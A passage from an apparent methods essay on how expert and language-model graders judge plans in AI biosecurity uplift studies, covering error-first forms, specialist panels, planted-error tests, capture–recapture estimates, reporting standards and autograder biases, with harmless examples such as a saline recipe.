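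When one person checks the details and another judges the plan, the checker doesn't need an opinion of the plan, and so has less reason to overlook a doubtful figure because the plan makes a good impression. Separating the jobs also saves expert time, because a research assistant can find out whether Halovance-9 is in any catalogue, leaving the expert to decide whether the recipe needs it. Quantities are harder to delegate, since the checker must know that a 0.9% solution contains 9 g per litre, or find a reliable recipe to compare it with.

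No published trial seems to have tested separate fact-checking. The nearest evidence is from COBPeer, where the ninth item had beginners compare each paper with its public registration. They found 22 of the 36 papers whose main outcome had changed, while the journals' reviewers found 4. The beginners also wrongly flagged 19 of the other 83 papers, while the reviewers wrongly flagged 2.

Many graders decide for themselves when to look something up. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes graders with master's degrees or PhDs who marked essays without knowing which writers had used AI. They were instructed to consult outside sources "if needed", but a fluent essay may never seem to need checking. The rubric scored writing style separately, though graders may still let style affect the other scores.

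The time needed for fact-checking depends on how many details a plan contains. A plan with 60 checkable details takes three hours to check at three minutes per detail. AI-assisted plans may have more details, so researchers should allot time per detail rather than per plan. If every plan got one hour, graders would check a smaller share of the details in the more detailed plans.

Looking things up will not reveal a missing step or a real product that is wrong for the purpose, so the grader still has to check for both.

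### Give each part to someone who knows it

Suppose a plan has one fatal error and covers four fields. A specialist has a 60% chance of noticing an error in their own field and a 15% chance of noticing one in any other, and the graders' chances are independent. These invented figures give the following results:

| Who reads | Reading done | Chance that somebody catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Four experts from one field, when the error is in another | 4 full plans | 48% |
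| One expert from each field, all reading everything | 4 full plans | 75% |
| Two experts from each field, reading only their own part | 2 full plans | 84% |

The last panel does half as much reading as the others and catches the most errors, but researchers have to recruit eight experts.

There is some evidence that specialists help. In the two trials covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, papers improved more when a journal added a statistician to its usual reviewers. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.98), which would put an average paper with a statistical review above about 72% of papers without one. But the trials were small, with 43 and 62 papers analyzed, and they measured how clearly and fully each paper described its research, not whether the research was right.

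Specialists who each read a separate part of a plan can miss errors in how the parts fit together, as RAND's security experts may have done with one team's plan. One grader should therefore read the whole plan and check that each part supplies what the next one needs.

Job titles don't reliably show what graders know. The essay graders rated their familiarity with each topic before they started. Graders of attack plans could do the same for each part of a plan, and researchers could reassign any part that nobody on the panel knows well.

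### Rewrite every plan in the same plain form

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends hiding names and file details and shuffling the plans, but this does not change how the plans read. Researchers could remove most differences in style by having someone copy every plan into one template, with a row for each step and columns for the action, material, quantity and conditions. Both saline recipes would then look alike, and the 90 g would appear in the quantity column without the phrase "laboratory-grade" to make it seem reliable.

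The person rewriting a plan may change its content. Someone who knows chemistry might read 90 g, assume a typing mistake and enter 9 g, or fill an empty cell with a quantity that the participant never gave. Rewriters can also add errors by copying a number wrongly or misreading an unclear sentence.

Rewriters' mistakes affect measured uplift in the same way as graders' mistakes. Suppose 10% of control plans and 20% of assisted plans are sound, and the graders are perfect. If rewriters accidentally repair 5% of flawed plans and spoil 5% of sound ones in both arms, a true uplift of 10 points is measured as 9. The distortion is much greater if rewriters treat the arms differently, which might happen because control plans are rougher and need more interpretation. If rewriters repaired 10% of the flawed control plans and changed nothing in the assisted arm, 19% of control plans would be sound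 and the measured uplift would be 1 point.

*Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (2026), a different study from the one by Wu and Aji, describes a method that could help. The researchers rewrote scientific papers to change one feature of the language, such as how confident they sounded. They checked that the content was preserved and that the style had changed, then gave the papers to language models to review.

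No published study seems to have measured how many errors rewriters add or repair, but an uplift study could measure this itself. The researchers would plant errors in some harmless plans, have the plans rewritten, and count the errors that survive. If all 60 of the planted errors survive, the true rate of accidental repair is probably below about 5%. A second person should also compare every number in the template with the original.

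Rewriting plans into a template takes little expert time, but it can remove a participant's stated doubts, so the template needs a column for them. Rewriting also won't hide a plan's length. Researchers could rewrite only a random sample of plans and have different graders read the original and rewritten versions. If graders pass the originals more often, style is probably affecting their verdicts, though the comparison can't show which verdicts are right.

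### Test the graders on known errors

To measure how many errors graders still miss under a new procedure, researchers can give them test plans whose flaws are known, as in the planted-error studies of peer reviewers. If a test has room for only two kinds of plan, polished flawed plans and plain sound ones are the hardest for a grader who relies on style, because judging by style gives the wrong answer on both. Adding plain flawed plans and polished sound ones lets researchers estimate the graders' error rates separately for each style.

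Nobody should write a working attack plan to test graders, so the test plans have to describe harmless procedures. Graders would easily spot these among attack plans, so the study could also ask participants to write a plan for a harmless procedure and mix the test plans in with those. Graders' error rates might still differ on attack plans.

The results need a margin of error because chance matters a lot when there are few plans. A grader who flags 12 of 20 flawed plans has a detection rate of 0.6, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.78, so the grader might miss anywhere from a fifth to well over half of fatally flawed plans. With 48 of 80 flagged, the interval narrows to between 0.49 and 0.70. False-alarm rates are also uncertain in small samples, since a grader who wrongly flags none of 10 sound plans could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 28%.

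Researchers often hold calibration sessions, in which graders score the same examples and discuss their differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends these sessions, a minimum level of agreement between graders, and checks for drift, meaning gradual changes in how strictly someone grades. Agreement alone is a poor target because graders can agree on a mistake. Including test plans with known errors at the beginning, middle and end of grading would show whether graders catch fewer errors as they tire.

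Proctor, Dada and colleagues (2023), in *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, suggest using test papers in a similar way, to find out which errors reviewers commonly miss and adapt the teaching or the checklist to cover them. An uplift study could do this in a pilot, but should then use new test plans for the final measurement, because graders will do better on errors they have just learned about.

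Pay can also give graders a reason not to look for errors. The essay graders had a better chance of a bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders. This discourages carelessness, but a grader who looks up a claim that nobody else checked and correctly marks the essay down may miss out on the bonus. Researchers could instead pay graders for each known error they find in the test plans and deduct something for each false alarm.

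### Estimate the errors that everyone missed

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals, lets researchers estimate the number of missed errors without planting any. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half the population.

For written plans, two graders independently list the errors they find. *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes the calculation for two software reviewers:

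estimated total errors = errors found by A × errors found by B ÷ errors found by both

If grader A finds 6 errors, grader B finds 5 and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10. B found half of A's errors, so B's 5 errors are probably about half of the total. The graders found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different errors, so together they probably missed 2.

A small change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. With 2 shared errors the estimate is 15, and with none the formula can't give an answer. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. With more graders, researchers can estimate the total using the number of errors that only one person found. In an example from *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), six samples of test results contained 12 different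 software bugs, seven of which appeared in only one sample, and the estimated total was 24.

The simple formula assumes that one grader's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the other found it. This assumption fails when both graders tend to miss errors in the same smooth passages. Suppose a polished plan has ten errors. Five are obvious, and each grader has a 90% chance of finding each one. The other five are in fluent passages, where the chance is 10%. On average, each grader finds 5 errors, and 4.1 of those are found by both. The formula estimates a total of 5 × 5 ÷ 4.1, or about 6 errors, which implies that the graders together missed almost none, though they actually missed about 4.

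If a plain plan also has ten errors, and each grader has a 50% chance of finding each one, the graders again find five each on average but share only 2.5, which gives the correct estimate of ten. By these estimates, the polished plan would appear to have 40% fewer errors, although both plans have ten and every grader found about five in each. Capture–recapture could therefore create apparent uplift that the raw counts don't show.

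The estimate can also be too high. Two specialists who concentrate on different parts of a plan will find few of the same errors, even if each is thorough. A false alarm that only one grader raises also increases the estimated total. Researchers should use the method only when both graders have read the same text, and after they have agreed which entries are real errors. It requires a full second reading, so it suits a random sample of plans from each arm.

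### What to report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, several of which cover human grading. The left column summarises those requirements, and the right column lists suggested additions for an uplift study.

| STREAM requirement | What an uplift study should add |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the rubric, and any quality checks on it | Whether they wrote it before seeing any plans |
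| Graders' qualifications, employers, number and recruitment | Which parts of a plan each grader knew well |
| Instructions, blinding, graders per item and how they settled disagreements | Whether graders listed errors before scoring, how long they spent, and who looked up facts |
| How far graders agreed | Detection and false-alarm rates on test plans, as counts, for polished and plain writing |

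A study can meet every STREAM criterion on human grading without testing whether its graders notice errors. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard is not sufficient for uplift studies, and their early advice on such studies focuses on tasks, participants and control groups.

One of their model answers describes an imaginary test in which graders discussed any disagreement for 15 minutes and dropped the question if they still disagreed, which removed 7% of the responses. In an uplift study, this rule could remove the plans in which only one grader had noticed a fatal error. Researchers who drop plans should report how many came from each arm.

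Poor reporting also occurs in other fields. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found clear gaps in how language researchers describe their human evaluations, and recommends 20 criteria as a minimum. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored recent model reports against STREAM but left out uplift studies.

Secrecy is not a good reason to withhold the graders' test results, because a result such as "graders flagged 12 of 20 flawed procedures" would not help an attacker. STREAM allows a developer to share details that might help an attacker with an independent body, which then vouches for them in the published report.

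### Where to spend a few expert hours

Suppose a study has 40 plans, four graders and little money, and a full reading takes three hours. A single reading of every plan takes 120 expert hours, and a second would double that. I would add the procedures in this order, although no trial has compared them:

1. Use an error-first form with gates and an open question at the end. This adds little to the reading time, and the written errors make every later check quicker.
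2. Have research assistants look up products and citations, so that experts can spend their time on quantities and on whether the steps would work.
3. Divide the plans by speciality, with one person reading each plan from start to finish.
4. Test the graders once the first three steps are in place, because the detection rate applies only to the procedure they actually use. Twenty flawed and ten sound one-page procedures, at 15 minutes each, take each grader seven and a half hours.
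5. Give a second reading to every plan that passes the first, whichever arm it came from. In the earlier example, graders passed 28 of 100 plans, 18 of them flawed. If a second reader independently catches 80% of those 18, fewer than 4 get through. For 40 plans, this takes about 34 hours. A colleague should confirm any fatal error before the plan fails, because a second reading also gives sound plans another chance to fail by mistake.
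6. With any remaining hours, have two graders independently read a random sample from each arm for a capture–recapture estimate, and try the plain template on another sample. Rewriting all 40 plans should wait until someone has measured how many errors the rewriters add or repair.

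## Can language models find errors that expert graders miss?

A language model can read a hundred plans in the time an expert spends on one. Researchers could use it to score the plans in place of the expert, or have it give the expert a list of suspected errors to check. A model that only supplies a list can be wrong more often than one that has to judge the whole plan, because the expert checks each suspicion before it affects the score.

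### A model in place of the grader

In the earlier of RAND's two published autograder studies, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 language models answer biology questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques. Preliminary checks suggested that their autograder scored the answers as well as human experts did, but they wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

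In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of getting a model to grade four sets of answers that experts had already scored. They measured error as the average gap between the model's score and the experts', as a share of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 6, an average gap of 0.6 is an error of 10%.

The researchers got the best results from the simplest method, which was to give the model the whole rubric and ask for a score in one go. This cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to weaker autograders, not human graders. The 9-point cut, from 13% to 4%, came from computational biology tasks carried out by AI agents. The cuts of 21 to 25 points came from a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, which is weak evidence about grading a technical procedure.

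Dev and colleagues also asked three research assistants with little biology training to grade answers to 48 open-ended biology questions. The assistants' error was 19%, compared with 12% for GPT-4.1. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much, so it may be a good substitute for a non-specialist grader.

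Human graders seem to benefit from specific questions, but the models didn't always. They were generally less accurate with weighted sub-criteria than with the single rubric. Asking about one item at a time cut the error of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 26% to 16% on the biology questions, but made GPT-4.1 slightly worse.

All of these figures use the experts' scores as the correct answers, so they can't show whether a model catches errors that experts miss. Suppose experts read 100 fatally flawed plans and find the flaws in only 30. An autograder that found the flaws in all 100 would be marked wrong on 70 plans, while one that copied the experts' verdicts would get a perfect score. Dev and colleagues suspect that their tests may not be able to measure further improvement, partly because some of the expert scores may be wrong.

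A model that matches human preferences well may still be poor at identifying correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on choosing the better of two answers. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth at matching human judgements on general questions, but 20th on a set labelled for objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on both and matched about 96% of the correctness labels. Choosing between two answers is easier than grading a plan, though, because the judge can compare the answers.

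Simple agreement can also make a poor autograder look good. If experts fail 90 of 100 plans, an autograder that fails every plan agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so kappa is 0. The best judge in Norman and colleagues' study agreed with people on 85% of the general questions, but its kappa was only 0.51. Repeating the grading does not fix this, because two of the models gave almost the same verdicts each time while favouring the answer in a particular position.

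### Do model judges still prefer familiar and longer text?

Early model judges were sensitive to style. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of news summaries with experts' ratings. They measured each summary's perplexity, which is lower when its wording is more predictable to a language model. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, compared with 8.2 for those it rated 2. For summaries that experts rated 5 and 2, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8.

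GPT-4 also showed something like the halo effect. When it rated the coherence and factual accuracy of the same response, the two scores correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human ratings. An autograder like this would tend to give a well-organised saline recipe a high mark for accuracy even if it called for 90 g of salt.

Language model judges now prefer longer text much less consistently. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, which included models from early 2026. But they used only one set of instructions, and their method didn't separate useful detail from padding.

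*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges preferred padded answers, a Claude model preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When an answer was longer because it was complete, all five usually chose it.

The newest language-model judges may have overcorrected for padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed judges pairs of answers, changed a feature that shouldn't matter, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they asked the same question again. All five of the 2026 models they tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, tended to switch their verdicts away from the better answer when it contained padding. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for these models, compared with 37 and 21 for two older models.

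Emotional wording still changed the 2026 models' verdicts, and an invented citation on the better answer often counted against it. That may have been sound judgement, since some of the citations were implausible. The dermatology physicians, by contrast, were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it seemed to have a supporting source.

If assisted plans are longer and cite more sources, a judge that marks down padding and dubious citations could understate the uplift. An older judge that rewards length would overstate it. Researchers therefore need to test the model they plan to use.

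These results don't show whether polish makes a current model miss a fatal error. Lukassen and colleagues tested cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones, but not a confident one. In their tests of tone and padding, both answers were correct and one was clearer, so a judge that changed its verdict had not overlooked a mistake.

### Finding planted errors in protocols

Tests with planted errors come closer to the grader's job. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check short biology protocols. The model reads the experiment's aim and the whole protocol, then estimates the chance that each step contains an error, the kind of error, and whether the protocol as a whole is flawed.

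The researchers trained the model in two stages. They first used about 22,000 protocols with each step labelled correct or flawed. They then added pairs of protocols that differed in a single detail, such as 9 g of salt instead of 90 g, and trained the model to rate the flawed step as more suspicious.

They tested it on 2,649 other protocols, about half of them flawed. They also gave these to general-purpose models that had no special training for the task. Some of the results were:

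| Checker | Flawed protocols flagged | Sound protocols flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 79.6% | 9.4% | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 9.5% | 41 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 35.2% | 38 points |
| GPT-6-luna | 75.2% | 42.8% | 32 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 50.0% | 26 points |

GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 caught about three quarters of the flawed protocols but also rejected nearly half of the sound ones. If each checker made errors at its measured rates in both arms of an uplift study, a true 10-point difference would appear as about 3 points with either model and 7 points with BioPRM. OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest models might do better.

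A checker that the researchers adapted from medicine flagged more than 99% of the protocols, flawed and sound alike.

BioPRM was best at spotting a wrong operation, such as freezing the water to dissolve the salt. It did less well on wrong materials and worse still on wrong values, like the 90 g. It did worst when a step relied on something no earlier step had provided, catching only 49% of those errors.

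BioPRM probably has an advantage on this test, because its training protocols and the test protocols came from the same process. The protocols had at most seven steps, and language models helped create and label the errors. For part of the collection, nobody with biological expertise rechecked the labels. An attack plan is much longer, and its errors are unintentional.

Other tests give mixed results. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that four openly available models scored between 12.5% and 25.0% on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail and ignore harmless changes.

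One of those models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did much better on multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting molecular biology experiments. It scored 47%, while the median expert scored 33%. The answer options may have helped the model, as they seem to help people.

Every model scored below the experts' 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench, the test built from unpublished protocols, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Newer models may do better.

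A model that scores lower than experts overall could still be useful if it caught errors they missed. To find out, researchers would have to give the model and the experts the same flawed protocols and compare which errors each caught. Shao and colleagues compared only models, so their results can't show whether BioPRM catches errors that experts miss.

### A list for the expert to check

In 2024, OpenAI developed CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticized code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

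This is encouraging for graders, but a programmer can often settle a disputed bug by running the code, whereas graders of attack plans have to decide from their own knowledge whether a suspected error is real.

Step-level results give a rough idea of how long a list of flagged steps might be. In Shao and colleagues' test, GPT-6-luna flagged 57% of the flawed steps and 8.4% of the sound ones. At those rates, it would raise about three false alarms on a 40-step plan with one fatal error and have a 57% chance of flagging the error. BioPRM would average fewer than one false alarm and have a 70% chance of flagging the error. An expert could probably check either list faster than they could reread the plan.

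Suppose an expert working alone would catch the error 30% of the time, always recognises it when the model points it out, and misses errors independently of the model. With GPT-6-luna's list, the expert and the model would both miss the error about 30% of the time (0.70 × 0.43), so the chance of catching it would rise from 30% to about 70%. With BioPRM's list, it would rise to 79%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because experts may dismiss correct warnings and may tend to overlook the same errors as the model.

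The model's list can also mislead the expert, as planted false marks misled one of the translators. A grader who would otherwise have checked the 90 g may skip it if the list omits it. Graders should see the model's list only after writing their own, as with a colleague's list.

Each entry should also give a reason the expert can check. The LabCompiler software by Li and colleagues records the suspected defect, the evidence and the proposed correction for every change it makes to a protocol. If the evidence can't resolve an ambiguity, the software leaves it for a person to decide. For the saline recipe, "0.9% means 9 g per litre, but this step calls for 90 g" is much more useful than "concentration may be wrong".

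### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

A model may accept an error that it, or a similar model, would have made itself. If training makes "90 g" a likely continuation of a saline recipe, the same model may not flag the number when it checks the recipe. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured text that was more predictable to a related model, which suggests one way this could happen. But checking is a different task from writing, and a model that does the multiplication could catch its own mistake.

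Models used as judges often make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues compared ordinary language models with models that give only a probability for each possible verdict. Prompts had similar effects on the verdicts of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.95. They also cite a study of rubric grading in which other language models repeated about 96% of one such model's most confident wrong answers.

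These results are about judges that share mistakes with each other, not a checker that accepts a writer's mistakes. Some of the prompts may also have been hard for any reader. Lukassen and colleagues say only human judgements of the same material could show whether the difficulty is specific to models.

Blind spots shared by the grading model and the model that helped write the plans could distort measured uplift even if the grading model only assists the expert. Suppose every plan in both arms is flawed, and experts working alone catch 30% in each arm, so measured uplift is zero. The experts then get a list of errors from a model that catches 57% of the control plans but only 40% of the assisted ones. If the experts and the model miss errors independently, together they catch about 70% of the control plans and 58% of the assisted ones. They miss fewer flawed plans in both arms, but measured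 uplift rises to 12 points when true uplift is still zero.

Researchers could test whether a model misses the same errors when checking a protocol as when helping to write it. They could have two models help people write harmless protocols, then have each model check both sets for errors that laboratory work has confirmed. If both models did worse on the protocols written with model A, the errors in that set would simply be harder to find. If each did worse on the protocols it had helped write, that would be evidence that it misses the same errors in both roles.

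An uplift study could use a checker from a different company than the model its participants used, but that may not be enough, since Lukassen and colleagues found similar reactions in models from several companies. A model can check thousands of test protocols cheaply, so researchers can at least measure the checker's detection and false-alarm rates separately on AI-assisted and unaided writing before they use it.
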